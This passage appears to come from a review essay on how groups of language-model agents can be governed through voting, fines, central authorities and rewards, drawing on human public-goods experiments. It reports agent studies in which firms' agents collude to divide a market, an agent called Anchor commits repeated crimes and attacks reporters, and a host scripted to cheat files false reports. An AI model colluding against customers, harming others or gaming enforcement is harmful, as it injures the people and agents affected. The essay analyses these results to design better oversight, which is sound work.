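Llama, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini at medium effort joined the sanctioning group at least as readily as people eventually did. In the other five settings, joining rates ranged from 28 to 70 percent. About half of the settings therefore match the direction of the human result, but apparently none for the same reason. People tried both groups, saw which one earned more, moved to it, and began punishing when they arrived. The agents that joined did so from the start and mostly handed out rewards, while those that compared earnings tended to leave. On present evidence, the human migration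 to sanctions does not transfer to agents, and an operator can infer little from a high joining rate about whether a population will enforce anything.

A better test would start all the agents in the sanction-free group, tell them that both groups receive the extra tokens, and show them earnings from earlier rounds. The sanctioning group would have earned more than the other group in some runs and less in others. Agents that choose as people do should join the sanctioning group when it has earned more and hesitate when it has earned less. If they join equally often in both cases, they are responding to the group's description and not to its results.

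The human experiments suggest two changes worth trying in populations that behave like o1-mini. The first is adding a couple of scripted agents that always contribute and fine free riders moderately, since one or two such people in twelve were enough to start the migration to the punishment group in 2006. The second is putting a summary of an earlier successful run in the prompt. When Gürerk gave new participants the results of an earlier experiment, they were less reluctant to join the punishment group, reached full cooperation sooner and spent less on fines. If o1-mini agents still stayed out after both changes, something other than the lack of a committed core would be keeping them out.

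## Letting agents vote on the rules

An operator can have one group vote on its own rules instead of letting each agent pick a group. Voting requires extra model calls, and the group may choose badly, so voting is only worthwhile if it achieves something that imposing a rule would not. In experiments, people seem to cooperate more under a rule they have chosen than under the same rule imposed by someone else, which suggests that voting can have such a benefit.

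### Groups that choose sanctions may be unusual

In *Choosing the Stick or the Carrot*, Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010) let groups in a public goods game decide whether members could reward or punish each other. Groups that made this choice cooperated much more than groups given the same institution by the experimenters. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) offered groups a choice of peer punishment, a paid system of fixed fines or no sanctions. Both kinds of sanction worked better when a majority had voted for them.

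Neither comparison proves that voting helped. A group adopts sanctions only if most of its members want them, and people who want sanctions may be more cooperative to begin with. Groups that have sanctions imposed on them also include many people who would have voted against them. This difference in membership, known as the selection problem, could explain the entire gap between the two kinds of group.

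### Overriding the vote at random

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) solved this by having everyone vote and then ignoring some of the votes. In the experiment, 276 students at Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a random partner from the group each round. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the cooperator with 10. After ten rounds, the groups voted on a fine that would cut the defector's 60 points to 48.

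The computer then decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it ignored them, it also decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether the vote or the computer had decided this. The table shows how often they cooperated in the next round when the fine applied.

| Student's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
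|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row shows the comparison earlier studies made. It is misleading because 76 percent of students in the groups that chose the fine had voted for it, compared with 52 percent in the groups where the computer imposed it. Comparing students who voted the same way removes this difference. Supporters of the fine cooperated 24 percentage points more often when the vote had decided than when the computer had (p = 0.009), while opponents behaved the same in both cases, at least in that first round.

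Dal Bó and colleagues compared groups that voted to adopt the fine with groups that voted it down. They attributed 66 percent of the difference in cooperation to the fine itself, 26 percent to having chosen it, and 8 percent to selection.

Members also learn about each other from a vote, which could explain the effect. In further sessions, the researchers told some students with an imposed fine that at least two of the four group members had voted for it. Supporters of the fine who knew this cooperated only 62.5 percent of the time, so this information accounts for roughly a fifth of the effect.

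The evidence is weaker if each group counts as a single observation. Among groups that split two to two and then played with the fine, cooperation over the remaining rounds averaged 52 percent when the fine was the outcome of the vote and 44 percent when the computer imposed it. There were only 11 such groups, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.55). Later experiments by Kamei and by Chen used the same override and found the effect again.

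Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, weight supporters and opponents in the groups that chose a rule by their shares of the whole population, a method that doesn't require ignoring anyone's vote. In the Brown data, this reduces the raw gap of 22.1 points to 13.3 (p = 0.04).

They also tried it on a new experiment, in which 216 students added up numbers for either a flat fee or a payment per correct answer. Groups that had voted for payment per answer solved 6.8 more problems than groups that had it imposed on them (p = 0.03), but after reweighting the difference was only 3.5 and could have been chance (p = 0.21). The researchers suggest that choosing a rule may help by changing what people expect others to do. Those expectations were decisive in the Brown game, where cooperating under the fine earned a player more only if the partner was about 94 percent certain to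 cooperate. In the new experiment, each student's pay depended only on their own work.

### Punishers are milder when the group asked for them

Voting can also change how severely people enforce a rule. *Institutional Endogeneity and Third-party Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Marcin, Robalo and Tausch, 2016) reports an experiment in Bonn in which groups of three voted on whether an outsider could fine members who did not contribute. The experimenters used the same random override and told the outsider how the group had voted. Before play began, the outsider set the fines for all 20 rounds. Even the largest fine was only 27 points, one less than a member gained by not contributing.

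In groups that had voted for punishment, outsiders set fines at 14.4 percent of the maximum (about 4 points) when the vote had decided the institution, and at 40.2 percent (about 11 points) when the computer had. Where the vote had counted, each point of fines raised contributions more, and contributions started higher. But the harsher fines in the other groups eventually raised contributions further, and overall efficiency was about the same.

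### People often vote against sanctions

A vote is useful only if the group picks a rule that helps. Almost half of the Brown students voted against the fine. The groups that Sutter and colleagues studied usually voted for rewards, even though punishment sustained cooperation better. Similarly, many participants in Gürerk's experiments chose the reward group, which did worse.

Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Choice of Institutional Punishment Mechanisms to Promote Social Cooperation*, asked participants to vote after they had played with and without costly sanctions. Most voted to play without sanctions, although they had often used them. By contrast, in the experiments on migration between groups, most people eventually moved to the group with sanctions, and the groups studied by Markussen and his co-authors came to prefer peer punishment as they gained experience.

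How much practice people have, and whom they can punish, may explain part of the disagreement. After two pilots, Marcin and colleagues gave participants 20 rounds of practice without punishment and ruled out fines on contributors, because they wanted more groups to vote for punishment. In the main experiment, 48 of 76 groups did. The researchers made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one mattered.

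People also care whether a rule binds everyone. In an experiment by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), players could form an organisation that penalised its own members for not contributing, while anyone who stayed out could keep free riding. Groups often formed these organisations and earned more as a result, but players were unwilling to form one that covered only part of the group.

### Agents that write laws in code

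In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents much more control over their rules. The agents play GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the GovSim fishery in which five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. After each harvest, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Every agent needs seven fish per round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings together fall short.

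After fishing and talking, agents can propose laws written as short Python programs. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows voters the effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. Laws can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group. If an agent exceeds its limit, the software takes back the excess by default, so the limits are centrally enforced.

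Rehm tested eight models with five runs each, with and without laws. Groups without laws could still talk but could not make an agreement binding. The table shows how many groups reached the end without anyone starving.

| Resources | Sustainable catch after any decline (five agents need 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
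| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain under abundance is promising but uncertain. Its p-value is .035 before correction for the six comparisons Rehm made and .211 after. Much of the gain comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which overfished and failed to survive in every run without laws but survived in four of five runs with them. For the other seven models, laws turned failure into success in eight pairs of runs and success into failure in three, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ .23). Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws.

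Under fatal scarcity, catch limits alone cannot save everyone, because the lake feeds only four agents. Rehm tried three changes there:

- Letting the agents reason at length before proposing and voting raised survival without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. All eleven successful groups did it by removing members.
- Starting with 100 units in a common treasury also raised it to 27.5 percent, but ten of these eleven groups kept all five members.
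- Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised it to 15.0 percent, which was not a significant improvement (p = .062).

Under the outcome measure, a group is successful as long as nobody starved, even if it has expelled most of its members. An operator who wants to keep the whole group working should also count how many agents remain.

### What voters see on the ballot

Rehm traces many of the failures under scarcity to the vote. Across all three resource levels, groups with ordinary voting passed 35 percent of proposed catch limits but only 1.6 percent of proposals whose preview named someone to be removed. They passed removal laws more often when removal depended on a future condition, because the preview then showed nobody leaving.

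To test whether this difference in the preview was the cause, Rehm took one law from a run and varied when its removal clause took effect. Agents then voted on the versions in otherwise identical situations.

| What the ballot showed | Share of votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Removal now, with the victim's name | 8.3% |
| Removal now, with only the number of victims | 15.0% |
| Removal later, with the future victim's name | 32.6% |
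| Removal later, with no victim shown | 54.7% |

The second figure comes from a follow-up, where support for the first and last versions barely changed. Delay seems to matter more than anonymity, since hiding the name of an immediate victim raised support by only about six points. Naming the future victim lowered support by 38.6 points when the victim was the voter and by 5.5 points when it was someone else.

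When the law delayed the removal, two thirds of voters mentioned it in their written reasons, so the agents had not simply missed the clause. Support for both versions fell when voters saw the full source code instead of a summary, but it was still 35.4 percent for delayed removal, compared with 4.2 percent for immediate removal.

These laws were meant to reduce the population that had to be fed, and most did not punish free riding. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether agents would vote for deterrent sanctions. But it does give a strong reason not to rely on a preview of what a conditional rule would do today when agents vote on it. An operator could simulate each proposed law under several possible future states and put the results on the ballot.

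However, passing more removal laws would not necessarily save the group. When a single decision-maker replaced the vote, it enacted every removal law it proposed, and most of those groups still failed. Rehm points out that these groups also passed far fewer laws than the groups that reasoned at length, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of abolishing the vote.

### Thirty groups and no peer punishment

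In Rehm's game, the software carried out whatever the agents decided. In Niranjani, Kumar and Tan's *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents instead wrote constitutions in ordinary language, which the software added to their prompts. Groups of six agents, all running on GPT-OSS-120B, played a public goods game, a trading game or a resource-gathering game on a grid. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the group adopted those that won a majority.

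Niranjani and colleagues gave other groups an "evolved" constitution, which an automated search had produced beforehand. A language model wrote and revised candidate rules, and the search kept those that scored well in trial games. The researchers ran each condition ten times and gave it a score that combined productivity, survival and conflict. The practical maximum was about 0.6.

| Game | No constitution | Written by the group | Evolved |
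|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Grid | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

None of the 30 groups that wrote their own constitution adopted peer punishment, but the evolved constitution for the public goods game included a rule that agents should fine anyone who contributed less than the full ten tokens. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members.

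The count of 30 makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because only the ten groups in the public goods game could buy fines. Agents on the grid could attack or steal from each other, but traders had no comparable action. If each group had a one in five chance of adopting peer punishment, all ten would still go without it about 11 percent of the time. The standard text of the deliberation prompt also did not remind agents that fines were available.

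In 29 of the 30 groups, the agents adopted penalties, such as smaller shares for low contributors, but left it to an authority to apply them. The game had no such authority, so nobody applied the penalties. The agents may have preferred central enforcement and assumed that the software would provide it. An operator who lets agents write rules in ordinary language should tell them which rules the system can enforce.

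It is also doubtful that fines made the evolved constitution better. Niranjani and colleagues recorded no spending on fines in any public goods run. The constitution's first rule required agents to contribute all ten tokens, and their earnings suggest that they almost always did. They kept contributing when the researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75, even though every contribution then made the group poorer. As a result, they scored worse than groups with no constitution (0.48 against 0.51). This looks more like following an instruction than responding to a threat. Running the same constitution without the rule about fines would settle the question.

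The benefit of the constitutions that groups wrote themselves is also uncertain. At the usual multiplier of 1.5, agents in these groups ended the public goods game with about 47 tokens more than agents without a constitution. They were still about 31 tokens ahead at a multiplier of 1, where contributions only move tokens between agents, so extra cooperation cannot have produced that lead. Missed turns or unrecorded fines in the groups without a constitution might explain it.

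### Separating the rule from the choice

Any benefit in these agent experiments could come from having rules, from choosing them, or from both, because none of the experiments overrode votes at random. Rehm compared groups that could make binding laws with groups that could not, and Niranjani and colleagues compared constitutions with different contents. In Gupta and colleagues' study, fishing villages that could not vote on a policy had no shared policy at all.

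Groups can develop differently even when all the agents run on one model, so the selection problem remains. Under fatal scarcity, all seven groups that first removed a member in the first three rounds reached the end without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. Rehm warns that groups healthy enough to pass rules early might have survived anyway.

The reweighting method works poorly for agents because it assumes that members vote independently, and agents that share a model and read the same discussion probably don't. When Dal Bó and colleagues simulated groups whose members resembled each other, the method gave a false positive about 15 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

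Copied runs offer a better test. The operator can copy a run just after a law has passed and continue it in three ways:

1. The law takes effect, and the prompt tells the agents that their vote decided this.
2. The same law takes effect, but the prompt tells them that the system ignored the vote and picked the law at random.
3. No law takes effect, and the prompt tells them that the system ignored the vote.

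All three copies should show the same vote count. The difference between the first two then measures the effect of choosing, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the law. Dal Bó and colleagues raise the concern that people might react to having their votes ignored. Agents might too, so the operator should also give the law to a new group that never voted.

It is hard to predict whether choosing the rules will affect how agents cooperate. If choosing helps people cooperate by changing what they expect of each other, it could also help the models tested by Huynh and colleagues, which responded strongly to what their partners did. It would probably do little for agents that barely adjust their behavior during a run. If the first two copies cooperate equally often across several models, the operator can skip the vote and impose a rule that has worked in another group.

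## Giving enforcement to a central authority

Somebody has to enforce a group's rules, whether the group votes on them or receives them. Most large human groups eventually move this job from individual members to a police force, a court or a hired guard. One reason is to avoid revenge. Kamei and Tabero note that peer punishment often fails to make groups better off when targets can hit back, and a member fined by an authority has no fellow member to blame. The other reason is that an authority can penalise members who refuse to pay for it, which deals directly with second-order free riding.

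In return, the group has to pay for the authority even when nobody breaks the rules, and it has to trust whoever runs it.

### Paying for punishment in advance

Economists study a simple form of authority called pool punishment. Before anyone contributes to the public good, each member decides whether to pay into a punishment fund, which then fines the free riders. Toshio Yamagishi used such a fund in the first experiment on punishment in a public goods game, which he ran with Japanese participants and published in 1986. He later repeated it with 48 groups of four in North America and got the same main results. The American participants trusted others more than the Japanese participants had, and they cooperated more than the Japanese when there was no sanctioning system. The two countries did not differ in how much people paid for sanctions, though he had expected that difference too.

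Paying in advance matters because it shows which members pay for enforcement. Under peer punishment, nobody pays to fine others once everyone contributes, so it is impossible to tell which members would do so if needed. A fund records who paid even in a round without free riders, and it can fine anyone who didn't.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) models the consequences. Players can contribute, free ride, or stay out of the game for a small fixed income. Contributors can fine free riders themselves or pay into a fund, and players copy those who earn more. For a population of 100, the formulas give these long-run shares of each strategy.

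| Sanctions available | Fines for free riders only | Fines also for contributors who don't pay for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | 14% pay into the fund | 100% pay into the fund |
| Peer punishment | 94% punish | 94% punish |
| Both | 95% punish individually, 0.3% pay into the fund | 100% pay into the fund |

The formulas assume that players always copy a higher earner, rarely experiment, and can choose not to take part. If everyone has to take part, free riders take over under either kind of punishment.

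Players could earn more than they do in the most stable outcome. With the values Sigmund and colleagues used in their simulations, players who all contribute earn 2 units each per game without a fund and 1.3 with one, while players who stay out earn 1.

### When people prefer to punish for themselves

*The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) tested the model with 238 first-year students in Vienna. The students formed 18 groups of 12 to 14 and played 50 rounds. In each round, every student either stayed out or chose a game with no punishment, with peer punishment or with a punishment fund. In half of the groups the fund fined only free riders, and in the other half it also fined contributors who had not paid the fund's fee.

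| | Fund fines free riders only | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the fund, round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the fund, round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Chose peer punishment, round 1 | 56% | 55% |
| Chose peer punishment, round 50 | 48% | 33% |
| Contributed, all rounds | 48.9% | 88.2% |

The fee was half a unit, and each payer added one unit to the fine on every offender. When the fund fined only free riders, a contributor who skipped the fee saved half a unit and risked no fine. Students who chose this game paid the fee in 54 of 1,149 decisions. When the fund also fined non-payers, skipping the fee made sense only if almost nobody else had paid it. With two other payers, a student who neither contributed nor paid the fee saved 1.5 units and lost 2 in fines. Students in this version paid the fee in 3,155 of 3,174 decisions.

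When the fund could not make everyone pay, people preferred peer punishment. Three groups settled on it, none settled on the fund, and six never settled on anything. Even with the stricter fund, three of the nine groups settled on peer punishment, and students earned almost the same in the two games (4.49 units per round with peer punishment and 4.46 with the fund). But the experiment's design favored both institutions. Under peer punishment, targets could not retaliate and nobody could fine a contributor, and the fund could not be corrupt.

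In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let members of the same group use both pool and peer punishment. In eight groups of five, members could pay before contributing for a fund that fined free riders, which the experimenters called "police", and could also fine free riders themselves afterwards. From round 11 of 25, both kinds of fine also applied to contributors who did not punish. Over the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid for the fund 87.5 percent of the time, and there was no round in which a majority used peer punishment.

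In six groups that had only the fund, extending the fines to members who didn't pay for it raised cooperation but cut average earnings by about a third. When all members contributed, each earned €1.05 per round if nobody paid for the fund and €0.55 if everyone paid its €0.50 fee. Traulsen and colleagues conclude that these groups would have gained by switching from the fund to peer punishment.

Much of this depends on the size of the fee. *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, by Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, found that people voluntarily keep up a sanctioning scheme when it costs little compared with the benefits of the public good. Second-order free riding disappears if the operator pays for enforcement, but it could return when several organisations share the cost. The agent experiments below do not test this, because the group does not fund its authority in any of them.

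### Automatic penalties against a cartel

The clearest success for central enforcement among agents comes from a simulated market. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents run competing firms that sell the same two products. Every round, the firms decide how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. Both firms can earn more if each concentrates on a different product. This cooperation harms customers, so the institution has to break it up, whereas in a public goods game it has to sustain cooperation.

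The researchers compared three regimes. The first had no rules. In the second, each agent's prompt included a ban on colluding, dividing the market and restricting output. The third used a rule graph, a public file that lists a firm's possible standings (active, warned, fined or suspended), what moves a firm from one to another, and how it can return to good standing. A program without a language model compares market figures with fixed thresholds and applies the penalties. Fines are 35, 75 or 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200.

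| | No rules | Written prohibition | Automatic penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (score 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The score measures how much more the firms specialise, and dominate their own product, than they would under ordinary competition. Each regime had 90 runs, in which GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against themselves and each other. The penalties lowered the score in all six pairings (p = 0.031, the smallest value possible in this test with six comparisons). The prohibition had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than with no rules (3.60 against 2.93).

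The threat of penalties alone was not enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times.

It is less clear that the fines caused the difference. Firms under the rule graph also received a notice every round with their current standing, progress towards relief, and advice to diversify across products, while the written prohibition was a fixed text without feedback. A fourth regime with the same notices and no fines would separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also chose the rule graph's settings after screening several candidates for their effect on market division, but describe no similar search for an effective prohibition.

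The outcome measure is also open to doubt because, like the thresholds, it is based on specialisation and dominance. Firms could improve their score by spreading their output without lowering their prices. Profits did fall by 16 percent, but fines probably account for part of that.

Fines can also deter collusion more easily than free riding. A firm in a divided market can usually gain in the short run by selling more of its rival's product, so the fines push it towards its immediate interest. In a public goods game, fines have to push an agent against its immediate interest. The experiment is good evidence that automatic penalties combined with regular notices can change what agents do, but much weaker evidence that they would make free riders contribute.

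### Managers drawn from the group

The authority can also be one of the agents. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, groups of five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. One agent, the manager, saw each member's contribution, while the others saw only the total. In each round, the manager could spend up to ten tokens on fines and up to ten more on rewards. Each token spent took three tokens from a member or gave them three. Some groups had a permanent manager, some rotated the job, and some elected a manager every five rounds.

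Agents running on Grok 3 went from 16 percent cooperation without a manager to 100 percent with one, counting any contribution above zero as cooperation. But only the groups with a manager could send messages, and in a separate experiment without managers, messages alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5 to 95 percent. Qwen Plus reached 62 percent with messages alone, and between 56 and 76 percent with messages and a manager. The manager seems to have added little for either model.

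A fairer test is to remove the manager but let the group keep its messages. In groups of five different models, this lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixes that included Qwen, and by half a point in the mix without it. This is some evidence that a manager helps when a group contains a persistent free rider, though there were only two runs per mix.

How the manager helped is unclear. In a further experiment, a manager on one model supervised four workers on another, and the table records no fines or rewards for any of the six pairings. Any benefit there must have come from the manager's messages or the mere possibility of a fine.

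Elections rarely replaced the manager. None of the 27 elections among agents on the same model did, and only four of the 48 in mixed groups did. The paper treats this as a failure of democracy, but the mixed groups with an elected manager already cooperated in 99 to 100 percent of decisions, so voters had little reason to want someone else.

Paying the manager did more obvious harm. When the manager received a salary of five tokens per round, agents on three models that had never offered private favours for votes began to do so, and agents on the two models that already did made more offers. GPT-4o agents made no such deals with or without the salary. An operator can prevent this trading of favours for votes by appointing the manager instead of having agents elect one. For four of the six models, groups with a permanent manager also earned slightly more than groups with an elected one.

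The experiment is also relevant to the earlier suggestion to hide who imposed a fine. When fined agents did not learn who had fined them or why, the share of messages with a broken promise rose from 0 to 4.3 percent for Grok, 2.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.0 percent for Claude. The changes are small, and the results come from five runs per setting with no margins of error, but they suggest telling agents why they were fined even when hiding who fined them.

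### Four studies of crime in a simulated town

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compares prevention with penalties in the same environment. Its four studies comprise 79 runs of a simulated town with ten agents. Each agent takes one turn per simulated hour, when it can work, talk, vote and so on, or commit a crime with one of four tools: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The town is a copy of Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a population running on a Grok model turned violent and died out within four days. The researchers chose Grok again as the hardest case, and ran every agent on Grok 4.20 without reasoning.

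The enforcement runs on CoordX, a protocol that turns each action into a signed entry in a shared record and can reject an entry before it takes effect. Two of the researchers designed this protocol and all three designed its rule system, so they have a stake in the results. To limit bias, they registered each study in advance and published every run and the code. The evidence is still limited because the studies used only one model and three to five runs per condition. Results also varied widely between runs under the same rules. In the first study, runs without enforcement had between 0 and 33 crimes. The researchers therefore report no significance tests.

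### Refusing harmful actions

When the software blocked every call to the four crime tools, no crimes occurred in any of the eight runs across the first two studies. Without enforcement, there were 12.3 crimes per run in the first study and 38.2 in the second. Signing every action without enforcing anything resulted in 8.7 crimes per run in the first study, but the difference from 12.3 is well within the variation between runs.

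The zero follows from the design, because the software refused every attempt. Agents still made 124 attempts, 109 of them by a single agent called Anchor. Other runs allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one of these, agents used up the allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. A list of forbidden actions therefore also has to cover the actions agents could substitute for them.

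Preventing crime also did not guarantee that the town survived. One of the three protected runs in the first study ended with only three agents alive because the others had run out of energy. The researchers changed the recharging rules before the second study, and the town survived in all five protected runs.

Agents could still use the permitted tools to mislead or insult each other. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure these harms or what honest agents might lose under such rules. Free riding gives the software no action to refuse, so contracts and mediators address it more directly.

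### Penalties after the fact

In other runs, the crime took effect, and the victim or a witness could report it. In one version, the software confirmed a report with a probability taken from New South Wales police statistics, for example 48.6 percent for intimidation. In the other, it checked the signed record for the crime and confirmed every report of a crime that had happened. A confirmed report led to an immediate penalty.

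| Study and condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Confirmed reports | Crimes against reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| 2, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| 3, uncertain proof | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 | 15 |
| 3, signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 | 17 |

Each row is the total of five runs, which lasted three simulated days in the second study and two in the third. The second study was a poor test of penalties because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and rarely did. In the third study they could report from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about one in three.

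Crime in the third study was lower with the signed record in four of the five pairs of runs. If the record made no difference, crime would still be lower with it in at least four of five pairs about 19 percent of the time, so the result could easily be chance. The prompts also differed. Agents in the second version read that "a reported crime is always proven", so the announcement alone could have had an effect.

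Penalties did not stop Anchor, the main offender in the third study. Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's prompt included a profile instructing it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor described a report as more conflict rather than a drawback.

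The other nine agents may be a better guide to how ordinary agents respond to enforcement. In the second study, their crimes fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 and 9 with it, even though total crime rose. The counts are small, but they are consistent with penalties deterring agents whose prompts do not ask for conflict.

### Whether crime still paid

As with fines in the public goods game, a penalty deters only if the chance of receiving it times its size at least matches the gain from the offence. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did a rough calculation for intimidation, the most common crime in their town. It gained the offender 80 points of Influence, a score that determined its pay for work, and a confirmed report cost 210. With 33 percent of crimes reported, the expected penalty was

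- 0.33 × 1.00 × 210 ≈ 69 points with the signed record
- 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34 points with uncertain proof

Both are less than 80, so offending still brought a net gain. An agent that calculated perfectly would have kept offending, as Anchor did. None of the agents faced an adequate penalty, so the study does not show that agents ignore one.

The shortfall with the signed record was small. Either a penalty of about 242 points or a reporting rate of 38 percent would have closed it. With uncertain proof, the penalty would have had to be about 500 points.

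A larger penalty may not have stopped Anchor. In part of the second study, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence. Crime fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three, so the gain does not seem to have been the main motive. If an agent offends because its profile calls for conflict, a larger fine in points may not deter it.

Repeating the third study with the signed record and penalties of 100 and 400 points would test this. At the same reporting rate, the expected penalties would be 33 and 132 points, well below and well above the gain. The researchers could test each penalty with and without the line about conflict in Anchor's profile. If crime were equally common under both penalties even without that line, the size of the penalty would not be influencing these agents.

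### Attacks on the agents that report

An authority that depends on reports gives offenders a new target, the agents that report them, even though central enforcement is supposed to end retaliation between members. Across the second and third studies, offenders committed 93 crimes against agents that had reported them, slightly more than one for every confirmed report. Of these crimes, 25 occurred in a single run.

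Anchor's crimes against reporters may not all have been revenge. It committed so many crimes that it would have hit some reporters by chance, and the totals do not show whether it targeted them more often than it targeted other agents. Still, the risk of retaliation is worth taking seriously, because Balafoutas and his colleagues found that people retaliate against outsiders who fine them. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping reporters' names out of the prompts, or avoid it altogether by using software that detects offences without reports, as in the simulated market.

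### When the authority cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action and judged every report. The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations and let Anchor's organisation run the platform. In some runs, this host let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log, and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents.

In the alternative, which had no host, each organisation checked every action itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it. The organisations judged reports in the same way, with the accused agent's organisation excluded.

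| Who enforces the rules | Crimes | Refused attempts | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Cheating host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| All three organisations, all honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| All three organisations, one cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 complaints that agents filed, including 15 from its own organisation's agents. Each false report led to a penalty for an innocent agent.

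The researchers scripted the cheats, so no model decided to cheat, and they expected these outcomes from the design. The table mainly demonstrates what a dishonest host can do, and is less a discovery about agents. An honest host did just as well as the shared record, so an operator who owns all the agents has little to gain from the more complicated system.

The researchers had expected the agents of the other two organisations to stop reporting crimes when the host cheated and nothing came of their reports. Instead, their complaints rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. No agent proposed removing any agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. Two simulated days may be too short for agents to notice a pattern, but operators should not count on them to discover that an authority is corrupt.

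Under shared checking, a single dishonest organisation could block lawful actions by its competitors, because every other organisation has to accept an action. The study did not test this weakness, since the cheating organisation in the experiment always treated the others' actions fairly. Two organisations that cheated together could also uphold false reports against the third, because nobody else would have a say in the judgment.

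## Using contracts, mediators, exclusion and rewards instead of punishment

Fines make somebody poorer, whether peers or an authority impose them. A group can also pay contributors, vote free riders out, or agree in advance on terms that make cooperation worthwhile. Among people, some of these tools have worked as well as punishment at a lower cost. Only one study has compared several of them with peer fines among language model agents, and the fines performed worst.

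### Rewards, expulsion and reputation among people

*The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007) compared fines with rewards that only moved tokens from the giver to the recipient. Group members gave fewer rewards as the game went on, and the rewards lost much of their effect.

Rewards did better than fines in an experiment by Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), which *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* later reanalysed. The experiment had 192 people play in fixed groups of four for up to 50 rounds. A member could pay 4 units either to give another member 12 or to take 12 away. Rewards kept contributions as high as fines did and left people with higher earnings. When members could use both, rewards raised contributions and earnings, while fines lowered earnings without raising contributions.

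However, these rewards gave recipients more than they cost the givers. Two members who reward each other gain 8 units each, even if neither contributes anything. An operator can copy this if the tokens are only ledger entries, but a reward of computing time only moves that time from one agent to another. Even generous rewards can fail, as in Gürerk's reward group, where contributions stayed low. Having the same three partners throughout may have helped Rand's participants, because they could return favours.

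*The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game* (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016) reports that when an institution hands out the incentives, punishment usually reduces free riding more than reward does. *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that combining the two greatly raised cooperation in an experiment with 280 students, where outsiders could reward or punish group members.

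Expulsion has some of the strongest results. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let members of a public goods game vote to expel others. Contributions rose to nearly 100 percent of members' tokens, and groups earned significantly more than those that could not expel anyone.

Reputation can reduce how much people spend on punishment without replacing it. Rockenbach and Milinski (2006) combined a public goods game with a second game in which people could refuse to help those with a bad record. People then paid to impose far fewer fines and aimed them at the worst free riders. Given a choice, they preferred both reputation and fines to reputation alone.

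Agents in the group-choice experiment gave more rewards than fines, but that does not show that rewards would change a free rider's behaviour.

### How a contract and a mediator change the payoffs

Contracts and mediators differ from rewards in that agents settle the terms before they act. As an example, two agents might play a prisoner's dilemma in which they earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Each agent therefore earns one more point by defecting, whatever the other does.

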